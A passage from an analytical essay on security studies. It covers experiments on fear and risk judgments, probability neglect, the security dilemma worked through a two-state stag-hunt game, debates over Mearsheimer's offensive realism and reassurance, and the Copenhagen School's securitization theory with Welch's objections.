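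The random assignment makes this good evidence that the material changed people's judgments, but the experiment has three limitations. No group was in a neutral mood, so the results show that frightened and angry people diverged, but not how far either moved from normal. The fear group also heard a warning about anthrax, which may have changed their estimates by informing them as well as by frightening them. Finally, most of the terrorism questions were about people's own reactions, and frightened people may be right to expect, for example, that they will sleep badly.

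The question about being hurt is a better test of accuracy. According to Welch, the average American put the chance of being hurt by terrorism within a year at more than one in five. In a country of about 285 million people, that would have meant 57 million casualties, or 5,700 attacks that each hurt 10,000 people. Respondents also thought, on average, that they were in less danger than the average American, which cannot be true of a representative sample.

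Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that fear goes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, and anger with certainty and control, and that people carry these attitudes over to unrelated judgments. Their *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and avoided risks, while angry people did the opposite. Newer work makes the theory less certain. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans online. It confirmed the predictions about optimism in general and about positive and ambiguous events, but not those about negative events or willingness to take risks.

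The failure on negative events matters most here, because threats are negative events. However, Lu and colleagues measured how fearful or angry people generally were, without trying to induce either emotion, so they did not retest the 2001 survey's finding about induced emotion. That finding still rests mainly on the survey's own evidence.

### Probability neglect

Fear may also make people less sensitive to how likely a danger is. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were as follows.

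| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of the money as to avoid a slight chance of losing it. They would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as to avoid a slight chance of one, even though the near-certain shock was 99 times as likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect" and argues that it leads frightened publics to demand protection against very unlikely disasters.

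The payments were hypothetical, and a related result did not replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee's article also reported that people cared less about probability when the prize was a kiss from a film star than when it was cash. The Many Labs 2 project (2018) repeated that experiment with more than 7,000 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. Probability neglect is plausible for intense dread, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, a government that cuts the chance of a terrorist attack from 4 percent to 2 percent would halve the expected damage but might leave the public as frightened as before.

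### Dangers that fail to frighten

Some serious dangers hardly frighten anyone. In a 2006 newspaper article that Welch quotes at length, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert asked why Americans worried less about global warming than about terrorism. He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks.

Four features of a threat provoke alarm. The first is an agent with intentions. Gilbert noted that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody, than about influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million people a year, because someone sends anthrax on purpose. The second is moral offence. Societies have moral rules about food and sex but not about atmospheric chemistry, so carbon dioxide does not provoke disgust. The third is immediacy, since people duck at once from a ball flying towards them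 but are slow to act on harm that is decades away. The last is sudden change, since people do not notice a change that is slow enough, such as a very gradual rise in the pitch of a refrigerator's hum.

Welch uses these features to explain why climate change became a security issue so late. In 1912 a science journalist calculated that burning coal at the rate of the time would double the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in about 200 years, and warned that this might affect the climate. Welch says almost another century passed before people widely treated climate change as a security problem. By then emissions had been too high for too long to avoid dramatic effects. He also mentions more ordinary obstacles, such as resistance from vested interests.

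Gilbert's explanation is appealing but incomplete. A possible effect two centuries away was not urgent in 1912, and some of the delay reflects how little scientists knew then. The ozone hole is harder for his explanation to account for. It had no villain, and chlorofluorocarbons offended nobody's morals, yet governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit these chemicals in 1987, two years after scientists announced the hole. The announcement was sudden, which fits one of his four features. But replacing a class of industrial chemicals was also far cheaper than replacing coal and oil, so cost may explain as much of the delay over climate change as the absence of fear does.

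### Shklar and Robin on the politics of fear

If fear responds so readily to agents and outrage, politicians can influence it by choosing which agents and outrages to discuss. Two political theorists drew different lessons from the power fear gives rulers.

Judith Shklar, who had fled Latvia as a child at the start of the Second World War, argued in *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) that liberals need not agree about the highest good, because they can start from the worst evil, which is cruelty and the fear it inspires. She accepted that some fear is healthy because it warns people of avoidable pain, and that any system of law relies on some fear of punishment. But she wanted to prevent the fear caused by arbitrary and unnecessary force, above all by officials, because people who live in it cannot be free. Her remedies were limited government, divided power and legal rights. Hobbes had relied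 on a sovereign to protect people from one another, but Shklar was mainly concerned that the sovereign would abuse its power.

Corey Robin argued in *Fear: The History of a Political Idea* (2004) that fear is a poor foundation for politics. In his view, political fear does not come only from human nature. Leaders help to decide what the public fears, and people with power over others, including employers, use fear to keep them obedient. During the anti-communist campaigns of the McCarthy era, relatively few Americans went to prison for their politics, but many more had reason to worry about their jobs. Robin also thought that people united only by what they fear have no account of the society they want, and he preferred to base politics on freedom and equality. In *Yours, Mine, but Not Ours*, published in Jacobin, he calls security the most potent language of political fear and the most effective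 justification for suppressing rights.

As Neocleous recounts, Hobbes wrote that people's fear of invisible spirits is the natural seed of religion, and that some men had cultivated this seed to govern others. The modern equivalent is threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports.

Robin is right that people cannot learn what to hope for from Shklar's argument. But she did not claim that they could, and his examples of intimidation by officials are what she wanted the law to prevent. Her approach is weaker against an employer who fires a worker for holding certain opinions, because limits on government do not reduce the employer's power. Robin and Shklar disagree more deeply about whether fear of cruelty can be a reliable guide when rulers have so much influence over what people fear. Shklar can answer that rulers have less influence over how prisoners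 see their prisons.

The experiments complicate Robin's argument. In Lerner and colleagues' survey, fearful people tended to favour conciliatory policies, such as better relations with the Muslim world, and angry people favoured harsher ones, such as deporting foreigners without valid visas. *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) likewise distinguishes the perception of a threat, which increases support for action against it, from anxiety, which makes people avoid risks. *Terrified or Enraged?* (Wayne, 2023) suggests that anger may matter more than fear in societies where terrorism is rare. Leaders who want public support for a war may therefore need to make people angry as well as afraid, and some of what critics call the politics of fear may rely on anger instead.

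### Is the absence of fear part of security?

Waldron and Daemen include the absence of fear in security, while Welch leaves it out. The experiments give some support to Welch, because in 2001 a short writing exercise and a recording changed how dangerous the coming year seemed to people but not their chance of being attacked. If calm were part of the definition, the researchers would have made the fear group less secure, and a government could make its citizens more secure with a soothing broadcast. Baldwin's definition allows a clearer description, in which peace of mind is one of the values that security can protect and the fear group lost some of it.

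Calm is also an unreliable sign of safety, especially from slow dangers without an enemy, such as climate change. It can make people careless, as Christian critics of *securitas* rightly warned. Fear is better evidence of danger when the frightened person has long experience of that danger. Villagers who live under a brutal police force know which officers to avoid and what happens to those who complain. Their fear is good evidence of danger, and it is also a harm the police have already done to them.

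## Whether states should assume the worst about each other

Governments seldom know a rival's leaders well, and preparations to defend a border can look much like preparations to cross it. Realists, for whom uncertainty mainly means fear of what others may do, disagree about how far a government should go in guarding against the worst. Its precautions may frighten a neighbour that had no plan to attack.

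### How the security dilemma works

The political scientist John Herz and the historian Herbert Butterfield described this problem separately early in the Cold War. Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950. He reasoned that groups with no authority above them must fear attack, so they acquire power. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst in turn. In *History and Human Relations* (1951), Butterfield explained why this is so hard to stop. People feel their own fear vividly and know they mean no harm, but they cannot feel the other side's fear, so they do not see why it should be nervous. Butterfield thought a great war could begin this way without any great villain.

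Step by step, the process runs as follows:

1. State A wants only to keep what it has. It cannot count on outside help, so it enlarges its army.
2. State B cannot tell whether the army is for defence or attack. Even if A's present leaders are peaceful, their successors may not be.
3. B enlarges its own army as a precaution.
4. A's leaders know that they are peaceful and assume that B knows it too. They conclude that B must have some other reason to arm.
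5. A arms again, and both states end up poorer and no safer.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example of the fourth step. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that the treaty creating NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear, and Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of aggressive intent.

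Inside a country, people can often protect themselves without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, the British complained that Germany's new fleet could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were half right, but overlooked that Germany's colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet, as the Germans knew well.

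### Offence and defence

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell if a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell the difference** | The most dangerous case. States can protect themselves only in ways that threaten others. | States alarm one another, but a modest response is enough to restore their safety. |
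| **Others can tell the difference** | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but an aggressor may still win. | The safest case. |

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions can matter as much as the conditions themselves. In 1914 most European decision-makers thought whoever attacked first would gain a decisive advantage, so each had a reason to move before the others. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. Jervis remarks that if they had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

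Offensive and defensive measures are often hard to tell apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, but a well-placed French reserve of tanks could have cut it off. Even forts can serve an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid. Some measures are less ambiguous, such as Russia's decision to build its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which slowed any army crossing the border in either direction.

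### A game for two states

A simple game shows how fear alone can produce an arms race. Two neighbouring states each decide whether to arm or show restraint, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A arms** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

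Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so neither is greedy. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will show restraint. Restraint then gives A an expected value of 4*p*, and arming gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Restraint is better for A when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two thirds.

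Suppose A initially estimates a 75 percent chance that B will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 3 to A and arming 2.75, so A restrains itself. Then a border incident frightens A's leaders, and their estimate falls to 60 percent. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so A arms. B had intended to restrain itself, but when it sees A's new weapons it can expect 0 from restraint and 2 from arming, so it arms too. A's leaders will probably think they were right to fear B, although B armed only because A did.

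Small doubts can also add up. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is peaceful. A would show restraint if it were sure that a peaceful B would too. But a peaceful B may be afraid of A. If A thinks a peaceful B has an 80 percent chance of feeling safe enough to show restraint, the overall chance that B will do so is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. That is just below the two thirds A needs, so A will arm even though it thinks B is probably peaceful.

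The threshold depends on how much A would lose if its trust were misplaced. If A's payoff for showing restraint alone were −10 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 92 percent confident. If good fortifications raised that payoff to 1, a little over 50 percent would be enough. This is why Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait on its island until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then.

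Officials can also forget that mutual restraint is possible. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

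### Mearsheimer's argument

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, draws the gloomiest conclusion from this predicament. His theory, offensive realism, appeared in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, lists its five assumptions, which are anarchy, offensive capability, uncertainty about intentions, the primacy of survival and rationality. As an argument for assuming the worst, they amount to this:

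1. No authority above states will protect them.
2. Other great powers have the means to do them serious harm.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, least of all its future ones.
4. A state that trusts the wrong rival may not survive, and without survival it can pursue no other goal.
5. A rational state should therefore treat the others as potential enemies and try to become as powerful as it can.

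In an interview published in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer called the first premise the "911 problem", after the American emergency number. He considers the third essential. Waltz had tried to explain competition using only anarchy and the wish to survive, but states that wanted only to survive, and knew this about one another, would have nothing to fear. Mearsheimer said that leaders cannot discover other states' future intentions because "they are simply unknowable". He has kept this position, and in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) he describes great power competition as endemic.

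In *Fear in International Politics: Two Positions* (2008), the political scientist Shiping Tang argues that scholars have only two basic answers to this kind of fear. Offensive realists tell states to assume the worst about others' intentions. Their opponents, including more moderate realists, reply that states should not always do so and can act to reduce the uncertainty. Tang observes that the first answer in effect removes uncertainty, since a government that always assumes hostility has no need to estimate others' intentions. He also argues that neither answer follows from anarchy, so each side has to add its answer as a separate assumption.

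### The premises one at a time

Slenzok, a critic of the theory, accepts that there is no government above states. But a state without a guaranteed protector may still get help. When Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, an international coalition drove it out within seven months. A small state would be foolish to rely on such a rescue, but even a fair chance of one makes misplaced trust less dangerous, so a state needs less confidence in others before it shows restraint.

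The second premise is true almost by definition, because nobody would call a state a great power if it could not hurt others. How much harm a great power can do, and how fast, varies a great deal. Jervis argues that nuclear weapons can have the same effect as a strong defence. A state whose missiles would survive a first strike can destroy the attacker in return, so nobody gains by striking it first, and it need not match every increase in a rival's arsenal. In 1978 he estimated that the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

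The third premise is correct about certainty, but in the game A needed only a probability above two thirds. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of English and Chinese writing on intentions, similarly concludes that uncertainty about intentions does not make them unknowable. Mearsheimer's best reply is that misplaced trust can be so damaging that the required probability comes close to 100 percent.

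That reply rests on the fourth premise, that error may be fatal, but mistrust may be fatal too. Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914 partly from fear of losing its standing as a great power, and by the end of 1918 it no longer existed. Dominance may make a state safer, but trying to achieve it usually has not. Slenzok notes that four of the five bids for regional dominance that Mearsheimer discusses failed: one by Napoleonic France, two by Germany and one by Japan. Most of these failures ruined the state that made the bid. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were exceptionally weak.

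Worst-case reasoning can also favour restraint, depending on which catastrophe the government considers. A government that strictly follows this reasoning ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the game, the worst outcome of restraint is 0 and the worst outcome of arming is 2, so A should arm even if it is 99 percent sure that B will restrain. But suppose an arms race is likely enough to end in nuclear war that mutual arming is worth −5. Arming then has the lower worst outcome, so A should restrain under the same rule.

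Mearsheimer himself does not mechanically apply the conclusion that states should assume the worst. His interviewers asked whether his theory justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq, since nobody could be sure what a nuclear-armed Iraq would do in 15 years. He answered that in an ideal world only the United States would have nuclear weapons, but that after weighing the advantages and disadvantages, he thought containing Iraq was far better than a preventive war. This sensible answer required him to judge how likely Saddam Hussein was to use such weapons or give them to terrorists. He could reply that he was relying on American retaliation rather than Iraqi goodwill, but he still did not treat the worst case as certain.

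### Wolfers's scale

To avoid both blind trust and automatic suspicion, Wolfers had suggested placing states on a scale of "attack propensity". At one end are states that will attack whenever they expect to succeed. At the other are states that would not attack whatever the opportunity, which is how he thought Canadians saw the United States. Only strength protects against the first kind. Arming against the second is worse than useless, because it may provoke fear and countermeasures in a state that was never going to attack.

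A government can never be certain where a rival stands. Wolfers placed the Soviet Union of 1952 at or very near the aggressive end. He thought most states that seriously worry their neighbours fall between the two ends but closer to the aggressive one, so they might attack but have not decided to. He therefore recommended building up strength while removing the rival's reasons to attack, but admitted that these aims can conflict. Weapons may frighten a rival whom concessions would have satisfied, and concessions may encourage an aggressor, as those made to Hitler at Munich did in 1938.

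A rival's place on the scale can change, partly in response to how others treat it. A state that assumes permanent hostility gives up this chance to influence its rival. It may also exaggerate a danger that its officials have already overestimated. Tang (2014), in *一个新的国际关系归因理论* ("A new attribution theory of international relations"), argues that people tend to exaggerate the malice of other states and underrate their goodwill. They say a rival had no choice when it behaves well, but blame its character when it behaves badly. Tang presents this as a theory for others to test and calls some of his evidence merely illustrative. If he is right, a government that estimates the chance of restraint at 60 percent may actually face a 70 percent chance, and would then be wrong to arm.

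### Can a state show that it is peaceful?

Sebastian Rosato gives the most thorough defence of the third premise. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. He summarises his reasons in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief for International Security. Only a handful of people know a state's plans to use force, and they can lie about them. Shared ideology proves little, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. Aggressors have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful states may want to look dangerous to deter attack. Even a correct judgment may soon be out of date, because leaders and circumstances change.

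The First World War example is weaker than it looks, because many historians would not call the Kaiser's Germany liberal. The realists' point about future leaders is harder to answer, but a state can often wait to see what a new government does. Jervis notes that an attacker usually needs time to build offensive weapons and can seldom hide them, so its neighbours may be able to arm once they see the build-up instead of decades earlier.

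In *Correspondence* (2015), Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato, but Glaser and Kydd had set out their own theories earlier. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Glaser argued that arms races are risky too, so a state that relies only on itself may sometimes do best by cooperating. It can show its motives by accepting limits on arms, choosing defensive weapons or making cuts on its own. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd explained that such gestures are convincing when they require a sacrifice that a peaceful state would be willing to make and an aggressive one usually would not.

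Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is peaceful. A friendly speech should not change that estimate, just as the neighbour's assurance that its troops were only on exercise did not. Now suppose the rival disbands the tank divisions nearest the border. If 60 percent of peaceful states would do this but only 10 percent of aggressive ones, A's estimate should rise to 30 in 35, or about 86 percent. If A also expects a peaceful rival to show restraint, it now has reason to do the same.

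A state can show that it is peaceful through gestures an aggressor would avoid, but these often leave it exposed. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, finds that reassurance is harder than Glaser's side had assumed, even in Jervis's safest case, where defence has the advantage and states can tell it from offence. Aggressors in that case buy defensive weapons too, so buying them proves little, and a peaceful state must make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when others can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage. Good intentions are therefore not easiest to prove in Jervis's safest case, although states there also have less need to prove them.

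Jervis suggests that states can learn about a rival at less risk by dividing one large bargain into many small ones. Suppose the two neighbours play the game ten times, each for a tenth of the stakes. A restrains in the first round and afterwards copies what B did in the previous round. If B always arms, A ends with 1.8, compared with 2 if it had armed throughout. If B follows the same policy as A, both end with 4, whereas A would have got only 2.1 by arming throughout. Assuming that B is one of these two types, A does better on average with this policy than by arming throughout if the chance that B will reciprocate is above about 10 percent. But A must be able to see what B does and to survive a round in which it restrains and B arms. A patient aggressor could also restrain nine times and attack in the tenth round.

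### Empathy and trust

Costly signals are of little use if the other side has already decided what they mean. In *The Security Dilemma* (2008), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler divide the problem into two decisions, how to interpret what a rival is doing and how to respond. To make these decisions well, leaders need to be able to see that a rival may be acting out of fear, and that their own conduct may be a cause of that fear. The book calls this ability "security dilemma sensibility", and Acheson and Connally showed little of it in 1949.

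Booth and Wheeler also argue that states cannot wait for certainty before trusting each other, since trust is only needed when people are uncertain. Someone has to accept some vulnerability first. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, had both developed uranium enrichment in secret. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents invited each other to the once-secret plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect their nuclear facilities. The visits were a gesture of trust, and the inspections meant that neither country had to rely on trust alone.

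Empathy can also mislead. Jervis writes that the British, partly because of their views on the causes of the First World War, were inclined to see Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances. A policy that might have worked with an insecure Germany helped lead to a war that devastated Europe. In January 1939, when Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Germany was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could now attack it successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He should have asked this earlier. Empathy can suggest another explanation for a state's behaviour, but a government still has to check that explanation against the evidence.

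### What evidence could decide

Part of the dispute is about what states should do, which their past behaviour cannot settle by itself. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, complains that Mearsheimer derives strict limits on state behaviour from the need to survive but offers policy makers little guidance on dealing with the consequences. The factual part is easier to test. Mearsheimer told interviewers that showing that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

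The end of the Cold War is the obvious test of whether states can reassure each other. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Mearsheimer's interviewers thought such moves had reassured the West, but he replied that the West relaxed because Soviet power collapsed. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato argues that the two sides remained acutely uncertain about each other between 1985 and 1990 and kept competing.

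The order of events counts against Mearsheimer's explanation. In May 1988 President Reagan said in Moscow that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. That was about 18 months before the Berlin Wall fell and more than three years before the Soviet Union dissolved. But the Soviet economy was already in trouble, and when George H. W. Bush took office in 1989, his administration paused to review whether Gorbachev's changes would last. American leaders seem to have become less suspicious gradually, as Kydd would expect, without ever becoming as confident as Rosato requires. Better evidence would come from cases where a state sent costly signals while its power stayed the same.

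Historians could also collect officials' private judgments of a rival's intentions and compare them with archives opened decades later. Most states do not attack a given neighbour in a given year, so an official who always answered "peaceful" would usually be right. To refute Rosato, officials would have to do clearly better than that. Some cases would remain undecided. For example, scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or dominance. Cases in which a government assumed the worst are even less informative, because the fact that its rival later armed does not show what the rival would have done if the government had not frightened it.

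## How an issue comes to be treated as a security threat

A government that assumes the worst about a rival still needs other people's consent to act. Parliaments fund armies, judges can release detainees, and citizens may resist the draft. From the late 1980s, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver and his colleagues in Copenhagen studied how leaders get this consent and called the process securitization.

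### The Copenhagen School's account

The standard statement of securitization theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In a later definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, securitization leads a political community to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object" and allows a call for "urgent and exceptional measures". The referent object is whatever needs protecting, and an existential threat is a threat to its survival.

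The country that imports its gas through one pipeline illustrates the theory. Suppose the energy minister fails to win money for storage in the ordinary budget, then tells parliament that the neighbour could close the valve in January and end the country's independence. The minister asks for power to seize land without the usual hearings and to keep the building contracts secret.

| Part of the theory | In this case |
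|---|---|
| Securitizing actor, who makes the claim | The energy minister |
| Referent object | The country's independence |
| Existential threat | The neighbour's power to cut off the gas |
| Audience, whose acceptance the speaker needs | Parliament |
| Exceptional measures | Seizing land without hearings, secret contracts |

The speech by itself is only a "securitizing move". If parliament sends the proposal back to the planning committee, the move has failed.

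Some speakers are more likely than others to get an issue accepted as a security threat. Paul and Anne Ehrlich raised an alarm about population in 1968, much as Mathews did in 1989. In *The Meaning of 'Security'*, Welch attributes Mathews's greater success to her credibility as an insider and to her presenting her proposal as an extension of the officials' own subject. The Ehrlichs had neither advantage, and officials in 1968 were preoccupied with Vietnam. Some versions of securitization theory allow only officials to make securitizing moves, which would exclude Mathews, but Welch sees no need for that restriction.

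The audience for a security claim also varies. *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (Vuori, 2008) applies securitisation theory to non-democratic political orders, where a leader may need to convince the army or the ruling party more than voters.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of how a country's response to a danger may depend little on the number of deaths. If a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the next country through air pollution, nobody expects that country to bomb it. If a missile from across the border kills five, the country might well bomb the launch site. The essay concludes that people construct security issues rather than simply finding them. But a missile is also evidence of the sender's intentions and may be the first of many, so people could have good reasons for treating it differently.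 The example shows that the number of deaths does not decide whether people treat a danger as a security threat, but other facts about the danger may still influence them.

### Why the theory leaves out whether the threat is real

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde study how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat, not whether the threat is real. In a passage that Welch quotes, they call it "neither politically nor analytically helpful" to define real security outside politics and then teach politicians to use the word correctly. They think it more useful to know who can securitize which issues, and under what conditions, since this might sometimes help people restrain a security dilemma.

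Vuori (2015), in *Securitization Forum*, recalls that securitization theory began in Europe late in the Cold War, when talk of national security was causing problems for democracy. The theory reflected a preference for "less security and more politics". Its supporters would generally rather see people debate religion and the environment on their own terms than as security threats. They call the return of an issue to ordinary debate desecuritization.

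In ordinary debate, the gas storage has to compete with hospitals for funding, and landowners can object to losing their fields. Once parliament accepts that independence is at stake, the minister can dismiss both concerns as distractions. Security then comes before every other good, as it does in the prime value approach that Baldwin criticised. Here it gains that priority because the minister's speech succeeded, without any argument about what security is worth.

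An issue can also be presented as a risk, which is a middle course between treating it as a threat to survival and leaving it to ordinary politics, where people weigh it against other goods. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme that distinguishes threat from risk. Presenting a danger as a threat justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival, while presenting it as a risk justifies precautions and safety margins. The minister could therefore describe the storage as a 60-day safety margin, without asking for emergency powers.

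The preference for ordinary politics is easier to defend for gas storage than for an epidemic whose cases double every three days. Choosing between ordinary and exceptional politics requires judging how serious the danger is and how quickly it is growing. The theory's founders left that judgement out of their analysis.

### What a speech act is

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that perform an action rather than describe something. "It is raining" describes the weather and is true or false regardless of what the speaker wants. But someone who says "I promise to pay you" makes a promise by saying it, and a judge who says "I sentence you to five years" changes a person's legal position.

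In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin distinguished what people do *in* saying something, which he called an illocutionary act, from what they bring about *by* saying it, a perlocutionary act. A lifeguard who shouts "Shark!" performs the illocutionary act of warning swimmers. If the shout makes them swim ashore, the lifeguard has also performed the perlocutionary act of persuading them to leave the water. The warning is complete once they have heard and understood it, even if they stay in the water.

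Such acts work only in the right circumstances. In the 1951 film *The African Queen*, a ship's captain pronounces the characters played by Humphrey Bogart and Katharine Hepburn man and wife. Welch points out that this did not marry the two actors, because the actor playing the captain had no authority to marry anyone.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde compared securitization to betting, promising and naming a ship, writing that "By saying the words, something is done". Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, explains that the three identified two kinds of condition for success. The speaker has to follow the rules of the act, for example by claiming that survival is at stake, and has to hold a position that gives the claim authority.

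### Welch's objections

Welch replies that calling something a security problem does not make it one. An officer can order a retreat just by saying so, but a minister who calls a pipeline a threat may be wrong, as the American government was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. He concludes that securitizing moves are perlocutions because they only try to persuade. The philosopher John Searle counted assertions as illocutionary acts, but Welch sides with Austin. According to Welch, Austin finally decided that assertions were not illocutionary acts, since saying that it is raining does not make it rain.

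This reading of Austin is doubtful, because his last lectures in the same book treat stating as an act, just as warning is. The dictionary definition of "illocution" that Welch cites also gives warning as an example. The energy minister has still warned parliament and asked it for powers, whatever parliament does next.

Welch is right, however, about the completed process, because it includes the audience's acceptance, which no speaker can supply alone. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on ambiguous phrases in security speech, cites passages from the 1998 book that describe securitization as an illocutionary act and others that describe it as a process. Much of the dispute comes from using "securitization" for both.

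Welch's second objection, which does not depend on the theory of language, is that if there is no difference between real and perceived threats, nobody can say that an audience was mistaken to accept a claim. He wants to be able to say that some securitizing moves succeed when they should fail, and that others, such as Winston Churchill's early warnings about Hitler, fail when they should succeed. A historian using only the Copenhagen School's concepts can record that Churchill failed to persuade his audience, but not that the audience was wrong.

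Welch considers a more modest reading, in which the theory covers only the politics of labelling issues as security threats and takes no position on what is really dangerous. He finds this unsatisfactory too, because it leaves out how to protect things of value, and because people can hardly argue that something deserves the label without mentioning facts outside politics. But the modest reading is defensible. A historian can study why doctors believed in bloodletting without assessing whether it worked, as long as the historian doesn't conclude that the question has no answer.

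Welch also rejects the requirement that a threat be existential. American politicians have clearly securitized Islamist terrorism since 2001, yet he cannot think of a plausible way for al-Qaeda or the Islamic State to destroy the United States. The closest he comes is an overreaction that ruins American democracy, in which case the overreaction would be the thing to securitize. *Against Aschenbrenner* offers a similar case from the Cold War. The United States fought in Vietnam to stop communism, but it won the Cold War even though Vietnam became communist.

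These cases are consistent with the theory as originally stated, which requires only that a speaker present the threat as existential. On the evening of 11 September 2001, President Bush told Americans that their way of life and their freedom had come under attack. That is close to a claim about survival if a way of life can be the referent object, the thing that has to survive. But if any valued way of life qualifies, almost any serious harm can count as existential, and the requirement excludes very little. Welch instead lets the necessary level of harm depend on what people in a given society agree to treat as a security matter. This fits ordinary usage better but makes it harder to say where security politics begins.

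### Replies from Balzacq, Wæver and Vuori

Some scholars of securitization had already moved towards Welch's view of persuasion. Thierry Balzacq (2005) argued that speech act theory is inadequate for studying security in real situations, partly because many people who talk about security are insincere. This is a weak objection, since an insincere promise is still a promise. His proposal to treat securitization as a strategic practice is more useful. On this view, the outcome depends on the circumstances, the audience's state of mind and the power of both speaker and listeners. In the gas case, he would ask whether members of parliament remember an earlier embargo and whether the minister can influence their careers.

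According to Vuori (2025), Wæver objects that a purely social explanation would replace politics and responsibility with causes. If the cold winter and the old embargo produced the vote, it might seem that nobody chose it. The abstract of Wæver's *The theory act* (2015) stresses that people use language to establish roles and statuses, as well as to influence one another's minds. This is how "someone weak and without weapons" can sometimes get others to listen and even obey. Wæver is right that speakers can change a situation in ways their circumstances did not dictate. But explaining an action does not excuse it, just as a court can hear why an arsonist set a fire and still convict him.

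Vuori gives the fullest defence of the speech-act view, arguing that securitization can change people's rights and duties as well as their beliefs. If parliament accepts the minister's claim, the minister gains the right to seize land, owners lose the right to a hearing and officials take on a duty to keep the contracts secret. Vuori draws on Searle's formula for social facts, "X counts as Y in context C". Printed paper counts as money in a country that accepts it as money, and a pipeline can count as a security matter in the same way.

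Vuori separates three things that people tend to call success:

- The speaker made the claim in the proper form.
- The issue's status changed, along with people's rights and duties.
- The resulting policy achieved its purpose.

The minister might achieve the first two and still leave the country worse off, for example by provoking the neighbour. A failed move can also have effects, since members of parliament who catch the minister lying may assume that the next warning is a lie too.

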